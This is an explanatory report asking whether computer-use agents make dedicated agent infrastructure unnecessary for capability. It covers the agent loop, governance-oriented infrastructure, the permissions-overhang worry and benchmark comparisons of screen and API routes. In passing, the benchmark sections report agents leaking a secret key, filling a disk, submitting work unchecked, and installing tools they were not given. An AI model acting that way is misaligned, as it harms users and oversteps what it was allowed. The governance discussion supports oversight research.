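# Do computer-use agents make dedicated agent infrastructure unnecessary for capability?

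## What are computer-use agents, APIs and agent infrastructure?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "propose meeting dates by email", and the agent opens programs, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it judges the job done. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues) reviewed 87 research papers on such agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer computer use to software developers as a product.

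A computer-use agent can use a program that nobody has prepared for it, because most software already has a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. Programs have long used a separate kind of interface, the application programming interface (API), to send commands or requests to one another. More recently, companies have begun to build interfaces specifically for AI agents. If agents can work well enough through the GUI, it isn't obvious what these newer interfaces add, and people who argue about this use several of the key terms loosely.

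### How the loop works

The AI model never touches the computer. It takes in text and images and puts out text. An application written by a developer sits between the model and the machine, which is usually a virtual one, walled off from anything important. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lays out the cycle:

1. The application sends the model the user's instruction, along with a list of actions the model may request. Claude gets 17, among them taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen.
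2. The model works out what to do next and writes a request. At the start this is often just a request for a screenshot.
3. The application carries out the request on the machine and returns the result, which is an image for a screenshot and can be a bare "OK" for a click.
4. The model reads the result. It either writes another request, which sends the cycle back to step 3, or it answers the user in text and the loop ends.

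Developers normally cap the number of rounds, since a confused agent could otherwise go on running up a bill.

The agent sees the screen only through screenshots. Claude can bundle a few actions into one message (click the search box, type a phrase, take a screenshot), and the application runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because each action depends on the previous one having worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests telling it to take and assess a screenshot after every step. Sager and colleagues found that most agents in the research literature look at the screen only after acting and assume that nothing changes in the meantime, so they may fail to account for an email that arrives halfway through a task.

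The survey also gives a compact notation for all this. At time *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which is only a partial view of the computer's true state (a screenshot shows the front window and not every running process). Given the instruction *i*, the agent picks an action *a*ₜ according to its policy π:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

This is the simplest version, and working agents usually also take earlier observations into account. The formula is useful because it also describes an agent that uses an API, although *o* and *a* then stand for different kinds of things.

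A language model can click by writing the coordinates of a point on the screen. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, and one of the steps Claude requests is a left click at [512, 742], which is 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. Sager and colleagues describe other methods, such as choosing a cell on a coarse grid or predicting continuous values, and see no clear winner among them. General-purpose models learned to give coordinates fairly late. The software developer Simon Willison noted in October 2024 that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could return the coordinates of points in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do.

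The application then has to convert those coordinates, because the model often sees a shrunken copy of the screen. Anthropic's sample code multiplies the screen's width and height by the smallest of three numbers: 1, 1568 divided by the longer side, and the square root of 1,150,000 divided by the total pixel count. For the sample's 1512-by-982 screen, the factor is about 0.88, so a click written as [512, 742] must land at about (582, 843) on the real display. If the developer forgets the conversion, every click misses in the same direction. Google's Gemini models instead give every position on a 1000-by-1000 grid, whatever the shape of the screen. On a 1440-by-900 display, a Gemini click at (450, 120) lands at (648, 108).

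Some agents read a text description of the screen instead of a screenshot, at least part of the time. Browsers and operating systems keep this description, called the accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind users rely on. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets Claude read a web page in this form. The tool returns the page as lines such as `link "Getting started" [ref_2]` and `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`, and Claude can then ask to click `ref_2` without locating the link in an image. The reference still works if the layout shifts, and reading the tree often takes less processing than reading a screenshot. But drawing surfaces, embedded video and remote desktops often have no useful entry in the tree, so Claude falls back on screenshots and coordinates for those.

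Sager and colleagues think agents that depend on such text tend to be brittle, because the labels are optional and are often missing or wrong in real software, especially Windows programs. They recommend vision for any agent meant to work wherever people do. Of the 87 agents in their survey, 35 relied on text alone, though by 2024 images had become the most common input. Whether an agent uses images or text, it is still operating an interface designed for people.

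### One meeting, booked two ways

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheduling example to show the difference between using a screen and using an API. The user wants to schedule a one-hour meeting titled "LLM Agent" on Google Calendar for 4:00 PM on March 8.

An agent with access to the calendar's API can do this in one request. Google's *Events* reference page for developers lists only two required properties, a start and an end, and the title is optional. With a year and a Pacific time zone filled in, the whole body of the request might be:

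```
{
  "summary": "LLM Agent",
  "start": {"dateTime": "2027-03-08T16:00:00-08:00"},
  "end":   {"dateTime": "2027-03-08T17:00:00-08:00"}
}
```

The request goes to the address for the user's main calendar. If it succeeds, the service returns a record of the new event, and the agent doesn't have to interpret a screenshot.

An agent using the screen opens the calendar in a browser and takes a screenshot. It finds March 8, perhaps after clicking forward through a few months, and clicks the four o'clock slot. It types the title, checks that the end time is five o'clock, clicks the save button and takes another screenshot to see whether the meeting is there. The agent can misread something at any of these steps, and Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can compound.

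The comparison slightly overstates the API's advantage. Before an agent could send that single request, someone had to register an application with Google and get the user's permission for it to change calendar events. The screen agent needs a signed-in browser, which most users already have. The API agent is also limited to the actions the calendar's developers chose to expose, while the screen agent can try anything it can see.

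### Three routes to the same software

For the calendar there is also a third way in. The table sets the three side by side.

| Route | Made for | What the agent sends to book the meeting | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | People | A series of clicks and keystrokes | A new screenshot, or a text description of the page |
| An ordinary API | Other programs | One structured request | A record of the event |
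| An agent-specific interface | AI agents | A call to a tool named `create_event` | A result in a form meant for a language model |

APIs are much older than today's agents. Google's sample code for the calendar request books an event dated May 2015, when the only expected callers were conventional programs written by developers who had read the documentation.

The newest route mostly uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for offering tools and data to AI models. Google's *MCP Reference* for Calendar says that an MCP server connects an AI application to an outside service and translates the service's responses into a form the application can use. The application first sends a `tools/list` request and receives a list of the available tools with their specifications. Calendar has nine, including `create_event`, `search_events` and `suggest_time`.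 The model picks one and fills in the required inputs. Developers of API agents already did something similar by hand when they pasted function names and descriptions into the model's instructions, and MCP gives them a common format for this. Google now runs MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Chat and Classroom as well as Calendar.

These categories overlap. Google tells developers to enable the ordinary Calendar API before enabling the MCP service, so the agent-specific route looks like a layer over the older one. If an agent with MCP tools outperforms an agent using the screen, much of the advantage may therefore come from programmatic access that existed anyway. The label "MCP" also doesn't establish which route an agent is taking. Playwright, a browser-automation project, offers an MCP server whose tools use the accessibility tree to click buttons and fill in forms on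 ordinary web pages. The protocol is new and made for agents, but the tools still operate the interface that people use.

Code can also make it hard to tell which route an agent is using. A terminal agent works by typing commands and running programs, often to call APIs. It could book the meeting by typing `gws calendar events insert` followed by the same few details, as Mintlify's hosted documentation for a Google Workspace command-line program shows. That agent is using the old API and needs neither a screen nor an MCP catalogue. OpenAI recommends that developers using its GPT-6 Astra model for computer use also let the model write code, but that code moves the mouse or drives the browser. A script can contain loops and conditions, so it can make many clicks without returning to the model after each one. An agent that writes code may therefore be using any of the three routes, depending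 on what the code finally acts on.

Many working agents are hybrids that can choose at each step between the screen and programmatic tools. Zhang and colleagues imagine a bank that automates loan approvals with an agent that checks the applicant's credit score through an API and then updates a customer-records system, using the screen if that system has no API. Anthropic's introductory example for computer use gives Claude a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard, and Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses them together. A score for "computer use" may therefore include a good deal of work done off the screen, depending on which tools the testers allowed.

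### What counts as agent infrastructure

In the governance literature, "agent infrastructure" has a fairly exact meaning. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as protocols and technical systems outside an agent that are meant to shape how it interacts with its surroundings and its effects on them. The paper distinguishes this infrastructure from changes to the agent itself, such as further training. It compares further training to driver training, and infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that shape what happens when drivers of every quality meet on the road.

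They give infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or someone else who can answer for it. A number plate does this for cars. For agents it could mean linking an agent to a legal identity, certifying claims about how it behaves, or giving each running copy an ID.
- **Shaping interactions** covers the systems through which agents deal with services, people and each other. Examples include oversight layers that let a user step in before an action goes through, protocols for agents to communicate, devices that hold agents to their commitments, and channels that keep agent traffic apart from human traffic.
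- **Response** means detecting harmful actions and putting them right, for instance through incident reports or through rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

Chan and colleagues exclude from agent infrastructure the technical systems that agents need for basic operation, such as memory systems and cloud computing, though they allow that agent infrastructure will often build on or modify these systems. They expect it to open up new uses for agents as well as constrain them, much as secure web connections made people willing to pay for things online. Some of it, such as a more efficient protocol for agents to communicate, could plausibly make agents more capable as well as easier to supervise.

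Outside that literature, people use "infrastructure" for almost anything that gives an agent access to something. Browserless, a company that rents out cloud browsers, tells developers in its guide *Gemini Computer Use Integration* that they can build a computer-use agent without managing "browser infrastructure" themselves. By that usage, a hosted browser, an API and the server the agent runs on are all infrastructure.

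Because "agent infrastructure" has two meanings, people can disagree about whether agents need it and both be right. One person might say they don't, meaning that an agent can book a meeting by clicking. Another might say they do, meaning that without it the other guests can't tell whose agent moved the meeting or get the change reversed.

Real products can fit both meanings. Google's calendar server for agents gives access by providing `create_event`, and it also controls that access. The server rejects requests from an application acting for a signed-in user unless the application is registered as an AI-powered agent. Sensitive actions, such as changing a shared event, can trigger a request for the user's approval, and an organisation's administrators get agent attribution and audit logs. For AI applications that can't show those approval requests, Google provides a fallback address with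 a reduced set of tools and results, so what an agent can do through this interface depends partly on the oversight its host application supports.

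## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Google's calendar tool shows the argument on a small scale. An agent that can already book a meeting by clicking can't do anything new with `create_event`, but the tool does make the agent easier to identify and supervise. Extended to software in general, the argument goes like this:

1. AI agents can operate the interfaces made for people.
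2. Nearly everything worth doing on a computer has such an interface.
3. So adding dedicated agent infrastructure changes little in what agents can do.
4. Dedicated infrastructure does let other people identify, limit and correct agents.
5. So it adds more governability than capability.

The third claim follows less directly than it seems to, because agents that can manage without dedicated infrastructure may still gain a lot from it, just as someone who can walk to the next city may still gain a lot from a train. For infrastructure to add little, agents have to operate screens about as reliably as they would any other interface, and cheaply enough that nobody abandons a task because of the cost.

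The conclusion also compares gains in capability with gains in governability, which have no common unit. Governability is how far other people can attribute an agent's actions to someone and limit, interrupt and undo them. Researchers can count completed tasks, but nobody knows how to convert that count into governability. Read literally, the conclusion could be true even if infrastructure did almost nothing for either. The claim worth testing is that infrastructure adds almost nothing to capability but substantially improves governability.

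### Who has made the case, and who disagrees

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. Pieces of it appear in research papers, company announcements and essays, usually in answer to some other question.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) come closest to making the capability half of the argument in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They wrote programs that drew physical scenes on a screen and provided controls for moving around, so that a computer-use agent could do physical tasks such as finding its way through a building. They expect a sufficiently capable agent to perform equally well with these screens or with a text API, "although efficiency may differ". They don't discuss governance. Their work helps the claim that nearly everything has a human interface, because it shows that people can sometimes build a screen for a task that lacks one. But a screen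 built for an agent resembles dedicated infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, an announcement from October 2024, described a similar goal of having Claude use existing software as a person would. The company wrote that developers had until then built special environments and tools to suit their models, and that it could now "make the model fit the tools".

The half of the argument about governability comes mostly from Chan and colleagues. In one of their examples, a harmful message spreads from agent to agent like a computer worm. A service with a separate channel for agents could close that channel and leave the human one open. Chan argued more generally in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, that attempts to make agents themselves behave safely will always have limits, so people should also change the environment in which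 agents act. But Chan and colleagues don't accept that infrastructure adds little capability. They expect it to open up new uses and think agents might prefer a channel with simpler pages and looser limits, though they add that encouraging such channels could be time-sensitive.

In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a case that could support either side. He had built a working demo of a small app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu in a few hours. Adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, which he spent following instructions to click through websites. A good computer-use agent could have done that clicking without any change to the websites. Karpathy agreed that models can already click, but still wanted companies to accommodate them, because clicking is expensive and much harder for them. One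 hosting company, Vercel, was replacing each "click" in its documentation with a command that an agent could run.

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025), a blog essay about security, argues that graphical interfaces exist because ordinary people couldn't use computers without them, but that language models don't need them because they can reliably memorise commands. On this view, an interface designed for agents improves both performance and security, so there is no reason to expect the governance benefit to be larger than the performance benefit.

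*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) argues that even if agents become as good as human developers in the world's top 10%, they should still have software designed to help them. The reason is reliability, since a 1% chance of failure is far too high if the failure is a missed mortgage payment or a deleted customer database.

### The overhang worry

Some of the interest in the argument comes from a worry about building for agents too early. In discussions of AI, an "overhang" is a stock of something that sits unused until a change releases it all at once. A comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, mentions an overhang of cheap computing, in which running a finished model costs so little that a single training run could take the world from nobody having an ability to anyone with a copy of the model using it at scale. The discussion under *We are likely in an AI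 overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word for abilities that models have but nobody has yet drawn out. An infrastructure overhang is the stock of tools, accounts and permissions that people set up for weak agents and that stronger agents would inherit.

People have good reasons to build dedicated infrastructure for agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word "enveloping" for reshaping an environment so that limited intelligence is enough to act in it. For example, a company whose agent can't find the refund button in the accounting program might give it a `refund` tool, and later add tools for payroll, the customer database and email. The company might grant broad permissions because the agent is too clumsy to do much damage and an employee checks its work. Thousands of other companies might do the same through the same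 protocol.

*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* recommends designing systems so that one agent can replace another without further changes. This is sensible engineering, but it means that somebody can swap in a much stronger model in an afternoon without anyone being reckless. The new model immediately has all of its predecessor's connections, with permissions that made sense for the weaker model. If it had to gain access to one system at a time over several years, people might notice trouble and tighten the rules. The new model can also send commands much faster than an employee can check them.

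Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay forecasting rapid AI progress, also expected a sudden jump, for nearly the opposite reason. He expected weaker models to need a lot of tedious infrastructure work before they became very useful to companies, whereas a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that uses a computer much as an employee does, would need hardly any. Such an agent might arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker models, and the economic value of AI could then rise abruptly. If Aschenbrenner is right, strong agents will rely mainly on the software people already use, which exists whether or not anyone builds tools for agents.

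This is also the argument's answer to the overhang worry. If a strong agent can log in and click, a company can't keep it out of the payroll system by refusing to build agent infrastructure. The agent will just use a route whose checks were designed for people. In 2024, Anthropic reasoned similarly about when to release computer use. It thought it better to do so while models were fairly weak, and start on the safety problems then, than to first add computer use to a model with much more serious risks.

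The argument from computer use is a good one for access that the agent could have had through the screen anyway. But a company that would never give an AI agent an employee's login might give it a payroll tool, and then the tool adds capability however well the agent can use a screen. The argument also depends on how much infrastructure helps strong agents. If tools help weak agents a lot but strong ones hardly at all, there isn't much of an overhang, but there is one if they help strong agents just as much.

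### How to define the capability gain

Let S(screen) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes using the screen, and S(screen + infrastructure) the share that the same agent completes when it has the infrastructure as well. The capability gain is

G = S(screen + infrastructure) − S(screen)

with the same budget of money and time on both sides.

The budget has to be equal because agents can often succeed by spending more. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a model that ran for 20 minutes, at a cost of $9, and produced a computer game that didn't work. With the same prompt and a more elaborate harness (the software that surrounds a model and carries out its actions), it ran for 6 hours, at a cost of $200, and produced a game that did. If a tester gave new tools only to the $200 version, the tools would get credit for what the extra spending achieved.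 An equal budget also turns high costs into failures, since a screen agent that needs $3 to complete a task by clicking will fail it on a $2 budget. G can therefore be large on a tight budget and disappear on a generous one, so a figure for G is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

Comparing an agent that has only an API with an agent that has only the screen doesn't measure G. Suppose each completes 70 tasks out of 100. The difference is zero whether or not they complete the same tasks, so it doesn't by itself support the argument. If they complete the same 70, picking between the two routes adds nothing. But if both agents complete only 50 of the same tasks, the API agent completes 20 that the screen agent doesn't, and an agent that had both routes and always picked the right one would complete 90.

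For an agent that picks one route per task and never picks wrongly, G is the share of tasks that the API agent completes and the screen agent doesn't. The two success rates only put limits on this share:

max(0, S(API) − S(screen)) ≤ G ≤ min(S(API), 1 − S(screen))

If each route completes 70% of tasks, G could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points. An agent that switches routes partway through a task might do better, because it can finish tasks that neither route could finish alone.

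G can't be negative for an agent that always chooses the best available plan. Adding tools leaves every screen-only plan available, so the agent's best success rate with tools is at least as high as with the screen alone.

This assumes that the agent can ignore the tools with no effect on its performance, which a real agent can't quite do. Reading the tool descriptions uses up part of its budget. The agent may pick the wrong tool because the name sounds right, or change a record through the API and then act on a screenshot from before the change. It may also have been trained more on using the screen than on using tools. Extra tools can therefore make a real agent worse, and G can differ between models even when the tools are the same.

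G also can't exceed 1 − S(screen), so it tends to shrink as screen agents improve, even if the tools keep preventing the same proportion of failures. Tools that halve the failure rate add 15 percentage points for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and half a point for one that succeeds 99%. For mortgage payments, that half a point may be well worth having, so at high success rates it makes sense to look at the remaining failures as well as G.

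Testers also have to decide which infrastructure they are adding. They would have to compare an agent that has the screen, the API and the MCP server with one that has only the screen and the API to measure what the MCP server contributes beyond the ordinary API beneath it.

### What would refute it

Each premise could turn out to be false, and the evidence against it would look different in each case.

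| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Agents can operate human interfaces | Strong agents still fail often on ordinary software that people use without trouble |
| Nearly everything worth doing has a human interface | Many valuable tasks that no screen gives access to |
| Infrastructure changes little in what agents can do | A large G for hybrid agents, including the strongest, or a cost gap that decides which tasks are feasible |
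| Infrastructure lets others identify, limit and correct agents | Agents that are no easier to trace or stop when they use it, or that ignore it and use the screen |

A cost gap counts against the argument only if it determines whether a task is worth doing with an agent. Say an agent can do a task for $2 by clicking, or for 10 cents with a dedicated tool. If the task is worth $50 to the user, clicking is good enough. If it is worth 50 cents, only the agent with the tool will do it, so the tool has changed what agents can do in practice. Likewise, a slower agent is good enough unless it would miss a deadline.

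Agents that ignore the governed route would hurt some kinds of infrastructure more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, while a company can benefit at once from a system for reviewing or undoing its own agents' actions, even if few others have one. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an essay from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds a similar split in what companies will want to build. Users prefer agents they can control, so companies can profit from helping them do that. Users are less likely to choose an agent for its effect on risks to society, so companies have less reason to build infrastructure that addresses those risks. If the argument is right that agents don't need dedicated infrastructure to be capable, companies won't have better performance as a reason to build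 it either.

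## How well can agents operate screens built for people?

Researchers have mostly tested this with OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024 by XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong. The agent gets a virtual computer and an instruction such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." When the agent stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the right state, regardless of how the agent got there. The first version had 369 tasks. People completed about 72% of them and agents about 12%, according to *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025).

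These tasks are small. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed each one, found that the median task takes six actions. One example is filling the background of an open picture with green. Most testers now skip eight tasks that need a Google account, which leaves 361.

Agents improved quickly. In July 2025 XLANG Lab fixed about 300 reported problems in the benchmark and reissued it as OSWorld-Verified. The best system at the time scored 60.76%, and the best general-purpose model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 43.9%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). By June 2026 developers had reported scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to R&D World (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official leaderboard, where a Fable 5 run dated August 1, 2026 scored 86.0% and the top entry, a more elaborate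 agent system, scored 90.2%.

Scores much higher than this wouldn't be meaningful, because Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, such as a script that expects the wrong answer to a calculation. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds, because the human testers were college students, some of whom were probably still learning the programs, and XLANG Lab has since changed many of the tasks. Still, agents can now do most short jobs on an ordinary desktop, which they couldn't in 2024.

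### What happens when the work takes an hour or two

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the instructions in a PDF, finds receipts in an email inbox and charges in a bank account, and looks up the employee's details in an old report because they aren't in the instructions. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user, played by another AI model, about it before submitting. The researchers run their own copies of the inbox, the bank and 29 other websites so that every agent faces the same conditions.

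Each task averages about 27 checkpoints, which carry different weights. An agent's partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints it passes, while full completion requires passing all of them. The leaderboard also lists each run's step limit, estimated cost and tool setting, which can change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks when it could request only one action at a time and 20.6% when it could send several together. The second run had the best result in the paper and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per task.

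Newer models do much better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) described it as a model that can use software much as a person does, so that developers don't need to build an API integration for every application. This description is close to the argument's first premise. The scores below come from the paper, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page (Snorkel helped build the benchmark) and Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results.

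| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's researchers, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, another run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, September 2026, offline tasks only |
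| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |

The results in this table aren't comparable enough to rank the models. Snorkel's two results for Opus 5 differ by 13 percentage points in full completion, even though both used the same reasoning effort and tool setting. The benchmark's June and August versions have different tasks and grading, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI and Google left out tasks that need the internet, and Anthropic altered the test. At most, the table shows that the best models went from completing about a fifth of these workflows to between a third and just under half.

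Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for the latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but there is some indirect evidence that they are better still. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But only 34% of that test's public tasks mainly use graphical software, so the gain may have come from skills other than operating screens.

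The gap between the two kinds of score is informative. A finished task earns full credit, so it is possible to work out how an agent did on the tasks it didn't finish. In June, Opus 4.8 averaged

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

of the available credit on those. The same sum gives about 62% for Fable 5.1, although on its altered version of the test. Agents usually get well into a long task and then miss something.

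The value of partial work depends on who handles it next. If an employee checks the expense claim before it goes out, an agent that did 62% of the work may have saved some time. But if the agent submits the claim itself with the wrong amount, the company might have preferred not to use the agent at all. Full completion is the better guide for anyone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

Success rates also fall steeply as tasks get longer. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take around two and a half hours, and none completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 made little difference to GPT-5.5's results.

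People find long workflows hard too, though less so than agents do. Cristescu and colleagues, who work for the automation company UiPath, tested five models in 2025 on simple controls and on complex workflows in imitations of business software. On the simple controls, people succeeded 97.9% of the time and the models 67–85%. On the complex workflows, people who had never used the applications succeeded 61.2% of the time and the models 9–19%. Those models are old now, but the human score still means an agent can fall well short of 100% on this kind of work and match a new employee.

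### How much of this is screen use?

A high score on OSWorld doesn't prove that an agent is good at using a screen. Epoch AI estimated that an agent could do about 15% of the original tasks with only a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with typed commands and scripts in a further 30%. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of Python, and the checking script will accept the result. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets with code, even though the testers hadn't given it a tool for running code.

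*Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, reports a more direct test. The researchers ran two coding agents, which normally work by typing commands, inside the OSWorld-Verified machines and gave them the tasks without special training or instructions for using the screen.

| Model | Through the screen | As a coding agent | As a coding agent, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (in Codex) | 71.8% |
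| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (in Claude Code) | 68.5% |

So coding agents could do at least half of a benchmark that people generally take as a measure of screen use. Agents using the screen still scored 25 to 28 points higher on the ordinary scoring. Using the coding agents' audited scores shrinks that lead to between 7 and 10 points, but the post has no audited scores for the screen runs, and those might also be higher. A coding agent can also write a script that moves the mouse, so its score may include some screen use.

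Claude Fable 5's 86.0% still suggests that agents can use screens. Even if it completed every one of the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI thought needed little or no clicking, it would have had to complete (86 − 45) / 55, or about 75%, of the tasks that do need it. Epoch AI made its estimate on an earlier version of the benchmark, but small changes to the 45% wouldn't change the result much.

XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 around screen use, but agents mix their methods there too. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such programmatic work and about the same on the screen. These figures come from one run per model, so they describe how the models worked but can't show which approach works better. The agents that kept switching between programmatic work and the screen were the most likely to earn no credit, though they were also weaker models.

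Whether an agent clicks or types commands often doesn't matter to the argument about infrastructure, because the terminal is decades older than AI agents and nobody has to build it for them. It does matter when the agent is working on somebody else's website. A terminal on the agent's own machine can edit a spreadsheet stored there, but it can't change a customer record on a company's server unless the company offers a way to do so. In at least one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could succeed by editing the underlying data directly, which a real bank wouldn't allow. These scores therefore probably somewhat overstate how capable agents are on websites with no API.

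### What still goes wrong

Some controls are harder for agents than others. ComponentBench's *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents* divides web pages into 97 kinds of component, such as menus and date pickers, and tests agents on 2,910 small tasks. The agents succeeded less than 60% of the time on sliders, on drag-and-drop and on splitters, the bars dragged to resize two parts of a window.

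Dragging is likely to be a problem for agents because a slider that ends up several pixels away may give the wrong number, whereas a click can miss the centre of a button by that much and still work. Because the agent usually looks at the screen only between actions, it also has to choose where to let go before it has seen anything move.

Results also depended on the format in which the model received the page. Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 89.6% when it could also read the accessibility tree as text. GPT-5 mini ranged from 49% to 87% depending on the format. GPT-5.4, however, did slightly better without the tree. An interface can therefore seem hard for agents partly because of how a developer presents it to them.

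These models are several releases behind the current ones, and pointing has improved quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding elements in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The 60% figure is probably too low for today's best agents, but finding a slider is easier than setting it, so these scores don't show that the newer model can drag reliably.

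Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*ⁿ. ComponentBench gives the example of five steps at 80% each, for a 33% chance of completing all five. OSWorld 2.0 tasks can take about 300 actions. At 99% per action, the agent would complete about 5% of such tasks without error, and at 99.9% about 74%. The formula underestimates the success of real agents because they can notice an error and go back, but in the June tests every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

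Most failures in OSWorld 2.0 seem to have little to do with clicking. The paper describes agents that lose track of a condition in the instructions, miss a message that arrives while they are working, guess instead of asking the user, or submit the result without checking it. The agents did worst when they had to work out something they hadn't been told, keep track of many items, or decide which of two conflicting records was out of date.

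Agents can also cause damage while completing a task. One uploaded a software project as requested but included a file containing a secret key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

OpenAI's plans suggest similar weaknesses. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026), an announcement with a maker of contract software, the company wrote that it was exploring how to train models to understand a business's rules, carry out multi-step workflows and verify their own work.

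An API wouldn't obviously fix problems like these. An agent that forgets a spending limit can forget it just as easily when sending requests as when clicking. An API might help indirectly, since one request can replace dozens of clicks, leaving the agent with less to track and no sliders to drag. But an agent's failure on a two-hour task is evidence for dedicated infrastructure only if the same agent would have succeeded with it.

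## Given the same task, does an API or the screen succeed more often?

Answering this requires a matched comparison, which changes only the interface and keeps the task, starting state and success check the same. In one such comparison from 2024, agents succeeded far more often with the API than with the screen. In newer ones, agents using the screen have often matched or outperformed agents with programmatic access, and the result has depended mostly on what the researchers let the programmatic agent call.

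### The first comparison favoured APIs

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, tested three GPT-4o agents on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website. One agent could only browse, by reading each page's accessibility tree and choosing among about 14 actions such as clicking and typing. Another wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs. The third, a hybrid, could do either at each step.

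The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%. An earlier version of the paper gives 35.8% for the hybrid and the same figures for the other two. The hybrid's increase comes entirely from the forum site, where it completed 30 of 106 tasks in the earlier version and 55 in the later one.

One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the project and scrolled through a long list of other people's changes until it had used up its 15 steps, then concluded that the user had made none. The API agent used three lines of code to request the list and count the matching entries.

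The API agent did best on sites with good APIs. The table shows how many endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request) each site had and how Song and colleagues rated the API and its documentation.

| Site | Endpoints | Rating | Browsing | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, for software projects | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% |
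| The shop's back office | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Forum | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Tasks across two sites | – | – | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The forum originally had 18 endpoints, and the API agent completed only 9.4% of the forum tasks. The researchers then wrote 13 more endpoints, including one for voting on posts, and its success rate doubled. So part of the API agent's success came from infrastructure the researchers built for the test.

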